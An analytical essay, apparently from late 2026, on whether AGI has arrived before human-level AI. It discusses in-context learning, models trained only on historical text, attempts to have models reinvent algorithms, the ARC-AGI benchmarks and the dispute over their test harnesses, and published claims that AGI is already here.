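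One argument that training on human data doesn't count against generality is that people use nearly all their knowledge in writing. The next move in the record of a chess game depends on the rules and on what a good player would do. The next line of a proof depends on what follows from the lines above it, and a character's reply in a novel depends on what the character wants. Understanding these things would make some of the training text easier to predict, so a network can keep reducing its prediction error by learning more about almost any subject.

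In computer science, however, calling a problem complete requires a proof. The argument here shows at most that *perfect* prediction would require a very general ability. Real models predict imperfectly, and training rewards anything that lowers the penalty, including shallow habits. The BabyLM models learned a good deal of grammar but hardly anything about the world, so if mastering language leads to general ability, mastery has to mean much more than fluency.

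Language and thought can be separated in people too. Someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words but still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this, but he says that language models have no such clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. He adds that they can call on other programs where they are weak, such as a calculator for long division. This is a good explanation of why one can ask a language model for almost anything, but it doesn't establish whether the model can learn to do what it can't yet do.

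### How fixed weights can learn

In-context learning is the best reply to the frozen-skills argument because it lets a model learn without any change to its weights. This ability develops during training, without anyone programming it in, because the earlier part of a document usually makes the rest easier to predict.

Suppose a novel introduces a character called Marwick Dunn, and the name "Marwick" appears again ten pages later. A network that relied only on stored knowledge might give "Dunn" a probability of one in 10,000, for a penalty of 9.2. A network that looked back to see what followed "Marwick" last time might give it a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.1. Looking back lowers the penalty in the same way across millions of documents, so training strengthens whatever parts of the network do it.

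In a transformer, one such part is called an *induction head*. It works with another part, which attaches to each word a record of the word before it. When the network reaches the second "Marwick", the induction head finds the earlier word whose record is "Marwick", which is "Dunn", and raises the probability that "Dunn" comes next. This works for any name, including one that never appeared in the training text. The weights hold a small procedure for learning, and the model's input supplies what it learns. The same principle applies in more complex cases, such as when a user shows a model three examples of an invented code and asks for a fourth.

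BabyLM provides some evidence that models learn to use examples in a prompt only after a lot of training. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing entrants this way, but found that robust in-context learning did not emerge from so little data. They cite a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as much language as a child needs.

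Counting all of a model's training text as practice at particular skills is therefore misleading, since some of it produces the ability to learn new ones. When an adult learns a card game, we count the hands she has played, not everything she has heard since birth. If we treat a trained model the same way, its experience of an invented game is a page of rules and a few sample hands.

Critics sometimes answer that examples in a prompt only help a model recall something it had already learned. This is hard to rule out for a model trained on text about nearly everything. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a cleaner test in *Introducing talkie*. Their 13-billion-weight model, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed models trained on this old text a few functions in Python, a modern programming language,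 and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

The models trained on old text solved some of the programming problems when given a hundred attempts at each. That is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, a function in the prompt encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models of the same design trained on the web did far better, although the ones trained on old text slowly improved as they got larger.

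I think this is good evidence that in-context learning can do more than remind a model of what it learned in training. But what the models learned in context was very shallow, and the experiment can't show how much more deeply a stronger model could learn.

### Testing a model on what it has never read

In February 2026 Hassabis proposed a harder test: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to forget everything later isn't enough, because the later knowledge can still affect its answers.

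The early results are poor. 张 (2026) summarises them in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), an article for China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on a report in Nature. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. But it did not develop this, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics.

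Later knowledge also gets into these models by accident. A library may have given a book the wrong date, or a modern editor may have added a footnote. An earlier version of Talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took great care to prevent this in their model, TypewriterLM. When they trained it to answer questions, they rejected any sample answer containing a word that wasn't in the old passage the answer came from, apart from common words such as "the".

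A bigger problem is that all these models are weak. The table gives their scores on two multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easy school science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 36% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% |

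Talkie is only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, and nobody would expect either model to discover relativity. Talkie is weak partly because its training text is of poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw computer transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, which might be enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. The strongest models would still be untested, because their training data all includes material about relativity.

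In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of a famous algorithm. They asked the model questions about the algorithm and rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about it. Once the model had stopped revealing the algorithm, they gave it a programming problem that it could solve fast enough only by reinventing the algorithm or something similar. They repeated this for 20 algorithms and three models, with 128 attempts each.

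Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. The best model reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network in 88% of its attempts, but it never found Strassen's fast way of multiplying matrices. When the researchers described Strassen's method step by step, it succeeded 88% of the time, so the training that made it forget hadn't destroyed its ability to program. Preventing models from writing an algorithm's name, without making them forget anything, reduced their success by 19% to 39%. This suggests they normally rely a lot on recognising a problem.

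The true rates of reinvention could be even lower, because a model may still have traces of what it was supposed to forget. But most people couldn't reinvent Strassen's method either, and these models, with only 4 to 12 billion weights, are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that larger models of the same kind will still fail Hassabis's test. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by generalising from data, and he couldn't deduce its starting assumptions from anything else. He had to guess them, a step philosophers call *abduction*. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of those assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

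He may be right, but nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed this test. It sets the bar for general intelligence much too high, though it would be a good test of genius.

It is also not obvious that human text causes such failures. In July 2025 the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained an AI model on orbits from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system, even though its data contained no human text.

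### New proofs and new methods

Recently solved problems provide a test for stronger models, because a model that finished training before the solution appeared can't have read it. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and solved by the end of September. For 55, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. People solved another 36 and disclosed some help from AI. The researchers looked for solutions partly in public releases of AI results, so we can't infer that AI produces half of all new mathematics. They independently checked a complete proof or an exact certificate, such as a counterexample, for 85 of the 110.

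In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. Mullainathan adds that it still combined ideas from the existing literature, whereas Einstein's leap did not. Most human mathematicians also work mainly by combining existing ideas. The model can't have copied a disproof that nobody had written, so its training on human text didn't confine it to what people already knew.

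Models don't seem to do this reliably. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents a fixed budget and 50 of their problems, 40 of which somebody had already solved. They didn't count a problem if an earlier model from the same family had produced the solution. Without internet access, the best agent solved seven of the 40 and the worst solved none. Most of the successes were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. With internet access, the best agent solved 27, but nearly always after finding the published answer. The agents also tended to stop working on hard problems long before their time ran out.

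These results are compatible with the famous ones. If a company's system solves 1% of 1,000 open problems, the company will have ten remarkable proofs to announce. The same system would have about a two-in-three chance of solving none of 40 similar problems. The proofs show that a system trained on human text can go beyond it, but the benchmark is better evidence of how often this happens on an ordinary budget.

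Invention outside mathematics may be harder. Testers could ask a model to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that it had never seen. If the earlier method scored 50 on a benchmark and the human one scored 60, a model whose method scored 53 would have achieved 30% of the human gain. Testers could then see how close the model came, even if it didn't match the human method.

A single failure would be weak evidence, since plenty of capable researchers would fail too. But there is reason to expect models to do worse at inventing training methods than at mathematics. A computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty, so a system can make many attempts and discard the bad ones. Testing a new training method requires expensive experiments with noisy results, and the inventor has to judge which half-successful idea to try again. Goertzel's experience with Astra, the model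 OpenAI released in September, is consistent with this. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

### Learning that lasts

What a model learns in context normally disappears at the end of the session. A person who starts a new job keeps what she learns each day, and after a year she can do things she couldn't do in her first week. AI researchers call this lasting accumulation of skills *continual learning*.

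Late-2026 systems can partly retain what they learn by writing notes. An agent can save what it has found out in a file, and its harness can load the file into the model's context the next day. This works well for facts and instructions, such as where a company keeps its invoices or which supplier is always late, but less well for skill. An experienced engineer couldn't write down everything she knows about a large program, and a newcomer who read her notes wouldn't be as good as she is.

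Notes also take up space. An agent that wrote 2,000 words a day would have half a million after a 250-day working year. A standard transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. In practice an agent has to summarise its notes or search them for the relevant ones, and it can lose something important either way.

Changing the weights would avoid this, and developers already do it when they train a new version of a model or adapt one to a customer's documents. But it's a slow way to learn on the job. If a model learns only whether each project succeeded or failed, it gets at most one bit of information from a month-long project, while a person learns from dozens of small surprises along the way. New training can also damage old skills, the problem that Sutton and Javed hope to solve.

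Combining the experience of many copies would be harder still. Suppose one copy of a model worked as an accountant and another as a therapist, and the developer wanted a single model with both sets of skills. The accountant copy would have learned its clients' secrets along with the tax rules, and the developer would have to find a way to remove the secrets without losing the rules.

This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't mean that language models can't learn. Some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories but can still follow the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle and solve it. We wouldn't say they lack general intelligence, although we would hesitate to train them for a new profession. A language model is in a similar position, though it can keep much better notes. It can learn what fits in a session and a file, but is much worse at learning anything that takes months of practice.

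### Does it matter where a skill came from?

Training on human data doesn't in itself count against a system's generality, which depends on how much the system can learn next and how little data it needs. If two systems learn every new task equally well, it would be odd to call one of them less general because it had learned from human books.

The origin of a skill still affects what a system will be able to learn. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* by changing the training data. They focused on facts that appear exactly once. Statisticians use things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them were the only one of their species, there is roughly a 5% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, if many facts appear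 only once in a model's training data, that is evidence that other facts are missing, and a reason for the model to assign some probability to statements that aren't in the data.

In materials science and the study of how genes are switched on and off, models whose training data contained more of these one-off facts made more discoveries. Greater variety in the data didn't explain the result. The effect was weaker when the models' probabilities were badly calibrated. It could carry over from one science to another only if the training data covered both.

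Human data may therefore help a system find new things, depending on what the data contain. They also give some idea of where the system will struggle. Nearly all modern language models learned directly or indirectly from the web, as Levine and colleagues point out, so they may share the same gaps. People have published their mathematical methods in detail for centuries. To judge fairly how general these models are, testers should also try them on work that people mostly teach each other in person, and give them a few weeks to learn it.

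## What do tests in unfamiliar settings show?

One way to test a model on a task nobody has written about is to invent the task and keep it secret. Chollet's ARC puzzles were an early attempt, and they grew into the ARC-AGI series, which ARC Prize now runs. The tests rely only on core knowledge and provide very little experience to learn from.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

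A puzzle in version 1 or 2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 cells on a side. Suppose the left-hand grid of every pair contains several grey outlines, some closed and some with a gap. The right-hand grid is the same, except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. The test-taker gets a new left-hand grid and has to produce the matching right-hand grid. Anyone who understands inside and outside can do this without using language.

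People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle from version 1, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Version 2, released in March 2025, combines several rules. For example, the number of dots beside an outline might determine its fill colour. An average version 2 puzzle takes about 300 seconds.

Language models did badly on version 1 for years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. It reasoned at length before answering and had been trained on the public puzzles. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 92.5% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

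ARC Prize suspects practice explains part of this rise. A computer can easily check an answer to a grid puzzle, so a company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that work. The technical report gives some evidence of this from a test of Google's Gemini 3. The model received the grids as arrays of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour each number stands for. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does.

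Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) describes games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. For example, a player might press a key and see a blue square move right. A few moves later, the square touches a red cell and a shape in the corner rotates. The player might guess that the shape has to match another one before an exit will open, and test the guess. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

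The designers again kept to core knowledge, so they left out letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested the games for novelty, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

To find out how hard the games were, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play them in San Francisco, without selecting for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. It says humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that somebody solved each one, though a typical person couldn't solve them all.

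### How the scoring works

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the model's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who finished the level. If five people finished, $h$ is the third-lowest count. Thinking time and calculations that leave the game unchanged don't count as actions.

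Suppose a person needs 10 actions to finish a level. A model that also needs 10 actions scores 100%, one that needs 20 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 100 actions would score $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. But ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for finishing a level is about 4%.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. The score is therefore not the percentage of games a model can solve.

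Each level's baseline also excludes people who gave up on that level. A score of 100% therefore means completing every level at the median speed of those who succeeded. OpenAI estimated from the logs for the public games that the average human tester scored 48%.

The action count measures experience in Chollet's sense fairly directly, and much more directly than an ordinary test score does. It does not measure efficiency in the use of other resources, such as money and energy.

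### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When version 3 came out, the best score by a frontier model was 0.5%. A model that finished only the first level of each five-level game, at the baseline speed, would have scored about 6.7%, so the models were either failing even the first levels or taking far more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize examined 160 runs by the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both still scored below 1%. Scores then rose very quickly.

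ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that carries over its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a standard-harness score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7% for Fable, presumably with the provider's harness, since the page's scores for the other three models come from that harness.

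| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays within the range of human efficiency. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

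Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded the order in which to lengthen and shorten two coloured mechanisms. In another test, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze. When it met guards, it added rules for combat and later a model of how the patrols moved. It checked its predictions against what it saw on the screen.

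Astra mastered unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them, and its weights did not change while it played. Critics who say that a system with frozen weights can only replay old skills have to explain this result. It is much stronger evidence about in-context learning than the experiments with models trained on old text, whose best result was to change a plus sign to a minus.

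They could answer that the games weren't really unfamiliar. A company could prepare a model for version 3 by training it on thousands of small invented games, similar to what ARC Prize believes happened with the puzzles. ARC Prize tried to make this less useful by publishing only 25 games, keeping 110 private, and giving the private ones harder and mostly different mechanics. But outsiders can't inspect GPT-6's training data. If it was trained on similar games, that training would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's measure, and Astra would get less credit for each game it learned. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too.

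General improvement doesn't seem to produce these scores automatically. In October and November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on version 2 and 5.8% on version 3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Both models had learned to solve static puzzles about as well as the leading models of a few months earlier, but they could hardly play the games. A model can evidently have some of the skills that Astra combines without having the others, which fits the view of generality as a collection of abilities rather better than the view that a system either has it or lacks it.

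Astra learned from less experience than people did, but at a far higher cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It estimates that the electricity to power a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

### Is memory part of the mind being tested?

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so most of the gap between its scores of 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the difference in what information it could retain. The dispute about which score to believe began two months earlier, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

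OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems with the official test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 screens.

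OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarizes the model's history when it grows too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. (The official score of 7.8% came from harder, private games.) The new score is much closer to the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

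Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

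ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and each model has to select what to write in the notes it carries forward. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The provider's harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

The human testers kept their memories between moves. A person who lost every thought after each keypress and had only a few notes would also do badly at these games, and we would hardly blame poor reasoning. Astra's results also suggest that losing its earlier thinking lowered its scores. In the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". Oddly, in the standard harness it scored higher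 at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

It seems right to treat this kind of memory as part of the system, since everything in it comes from the model's own play. The standard score is still informative, because a system that depends on one arrangement of its memory may do badly when that arrangement changes. Claude Fable 5.2 loses about 16 points in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra loses about 30, so Fable is presumably better at deciding what to write down.

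Models score much higher with harnesses built specially for these games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything the model has seen, and use the program to plan. Two Claude models reached 99% this way. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that another such harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several entries from July at 99% or 100%, one of which cost only $400.

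All of these scores come from the public games, which are easier than the private ones and open for anyone to study. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game on which a model scored below 80, using a second model or a higher setting, and kept the better result. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a perfect score can mean. In ARC Prize's own tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Some of the intelligence in such a system comes from the people who worked out a strategy and built it in.

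But the strategy of stating a hypothesis and checking it against the evidence is hardly specific to coloured grids. The technical report predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would become part of the models, as step-by-step reasoning had. Astra writes and tests its own models of a game, which suggests that this may already be happening.

### What the winning open systems did

The annual competition is a different test, because entrants must run their systems on modest hardware without internet access and publish their methods. The 2026 results came out on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%, which nobody had reached before. A solver with 76 million weights and no pretraining scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard,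 compared with 7% or 8% for the earlier small solvers.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. It had also won a mid-year prize with a system called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, The Duck turns the state of a game into Python variables, and a fairly small open model then writes and runs code to investigate them. The team found that the model did better when it improvised than when it used tools they had made by hand. The two mid-year runners-up used a simpler method. Their models looked at pictures of the board, chose the next few actions and kept a page of reflections, which they updated occasionally.

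Another leading entry learned the games only through its context and its own files. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, explains that the system tries a short series of actions to test an idea about the rules, then records what it has confirmed, what it has ruled out and any reusable code. The files remain available when the model's context fills up and it has to start a new one. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for version 3, running for nine hours on a single graphics card.

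This shows that written notes can carry a skill as well as facts, at least when the skill is simple enough to write down as rules and code. It is weaker evidence of generality than Astra's result, because Frieder designed the system for these tests. None of its weights came from training on the test games, but one of the two final submissions for version 3 switched partway through to weights trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices.

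### Does passing the test make a system general?

ARC Prize counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. This is a human-level standard, but like the SAI that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, it applies to learning instead of present skill. AGI in this sense could therefore come before human-level AI on Nilsson's list, though probably not long before, since the system would only need training to get from one to the other.

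Judged by actions, GPT-6 Astra has met this standard for one kind of skill. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, mainly because the games have a tightly limited scope and format, and their rules and goals are deterministic and closed.

Determinism makes learning much easier. If a button opens a door every time, one press is enough to discover the rule. If it works on 70% of presses, a player who tries it once has a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that it does nothing. Trying it three times cuts that chance to about 3% but takes three times as many actions. Most of what people learn at work is more like the unreliable button. A new salesperson can't tell from one customer whether a pitch is any good.

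The games are closed because every level has a fixed goal, and the screen shows when the player has reached it. Marcus has long argued that success in a closed world, such as a board game, is a poor guide to open-ended problems, where nobody can list the possibilities in advance. A paralegal who joins a law firm has to learn what a good memo looks like there from people who may disagree, and she gets no automatic signal when she has written one. Version 3 answers part of this objection because, unlike chess and Go, it requires players to discover the goal. But they can still be sure that a goal exists and that a few simple actions will reach it.

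The games are also short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and Astra's memory had to last only until the end of the game, so a good score doesn't show that a system can build up a skill over months.

In April, the technical report had argued more specifically that reasoning models could automate a field only if they already had enough knowledge of it and could check their answers exactly. The September results cast doubt on the first condition, because the designers tried to make games that no existing knowledge would help with. Astra managed without such knowledge, unless OpenAI trained it on close imitations of the games. The results don't count against the second condition, because finishing a level is an exact check.

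One can object that ARC Prize will never be satisfied. It introduced version 2 after o3 did well on version 1, and version 3 as models were learning to solve version 2. The technical report itself describes the gap between present AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target". According to Faisal, version 4 should appear in early 2027 and will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas.

The charge is only partly fair. ARC Prize said when it launched version 3, before Astra succeeded, that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It has also kept the same definition while changing the test. Any test is a sample of the skills people can acquire, and a designer who believes a sample was too easy has good reason to draw another.

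But choosing samples this way affects whether AGI can come before human-level AI. If researchers keep looking for things that people learn more easily than machines, and call a machine AGI only when they can't find any more, then AGI will arrive only when a machine has gained the last of those abilities. A general but uneven machine could never qualify, however much it could learn.

Version 4 could also change the standard by requiring ideas that most people would never have. ARC Prize has so far kept only games that ordinary people could finish without training. If the new test does require such ideas, failing it won't show that a system learns less well than a human, and ARC Prize will be measuring something beyond its own definition of AGI.

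## Has AGI arrived before human-level AI?

Several researchers and executives have already announced that AGI is here, even though ARC Prize can still look for things that people learn more easily than machines do. The earliest announcements came when language models were plainly worse than people at many things. If those announcements were right, AGI came at least three years before human-level AI.

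### The 2023 claim

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argued that models such as ChatGPT had become general in five ways. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online. They could do many kinds of task, such as summarising, translating and answering customers. Some handled pictures and sound as well as text. They could converse in dozens of languages and translate even between pairs of languages for which their training text contained no example translations. Users could also teach them new tasks in a prompt.

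In-context learning matters most to the argument. Engineers who train a program on a hundred tasks have still decided in advance what it will do, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count that program as narrow. A language model can try anything a user can describe. They define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, and suggest asking a model for some. (Give and take would do.)

In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, and that passing a law exam didn't make a model a lawyer. But they compared the models to ENIAC, built in 1945 and still called the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, yet it could run programs with loops and conditions, which the earlier Differential Analyzer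 couldn't.

The comparison slightly overstates the generality of language models. With enough memory and time, ENIAC could have run any program, so its generality didn't depend on how well it did anything. Nobody has shown the same for a language model, and a system can attempt a task without doing it well. The older chatbot Mitsuku would also reply to almost anything, and it occasionally fooled people by abruptly changing the subject. A claim about breadth therefore needs some minimum standard of usefulness. The models of 2023 met a standard that Mitsuku didn't, since people relied on them for real translations and summaries. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wrote that these models could do "pretty much any information task" competently, which was too strong a claim because the models made mistakes in arithmetic.

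About a week later, Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the essay to a long line of failed predictions, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Those failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing programs that anyone could already try. Morris and colleagues, who rated the same programs as "Emerging AGI", disagreed with the essay much more about how good a general system must be to count as AGI than about what the programs could do.

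### The claim in *Nature*

By February 2026 the models were much stronger, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they begin with what general intelligence doesn't require. No person is perfect even in their own specialism, and no person can do every mental task, so a machine doesn't have to meet those standards. It doesn't need a body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.

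Chen and colleagues then look at increasingly demanding evidence, as we do when we judge a person. The easiest level is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next level is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary science, which hardly any human achieves. They think the best models had reached the first two levels, and that this is enough to count as general intelligence. We would call a person with that record generally intelligent.

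The argument is weakest where it infers intelligence from a record of performance. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus illustrate this with a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons also classified new photographs correctly, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about people. The paper also describes a comparison in which language models and human evaluators judged the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

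Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already replied to one version of this criticism. They think critics who reject a system that passes a test only because of how it works inside should either accept the result or improve the test. That seems right, and it answers the pigeon example, because a test of flexible reasoning would show what pigeons lack. It doesn't answer the news-source example, because a model that sounds confident on thin evidence behaves differently from a careful person, and a test that scored only the final ratings wouldn't detect that difference.

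Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This doesn't seem to count against generality, because companies adopt new tools slowly, and a machine that did every office job slightly worse than the present staff would be extremely general but might hardly affect output. Their complaint that economic definitions are a recent redefinition of AGI isn't quite right either, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industry and war.

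Other critics challenged the assumptions behind the question. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many people now expect an AGI to replace workers, which nobody expects of every intelligent person.

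The *Nature* comment has "human-level" in its title but compares the models with individual people, each of whom lacks most human skills. This is the most important thing about the comment for the question of order, because a machine can match one person's range and still be worse than trained workers at most of the jobs on Nilsson's list. So one can accept the whole argument and still hold that human-level AI, in the strict sense, hasn't arrived.

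### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He went further in another interview, quoted by AGI Society, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

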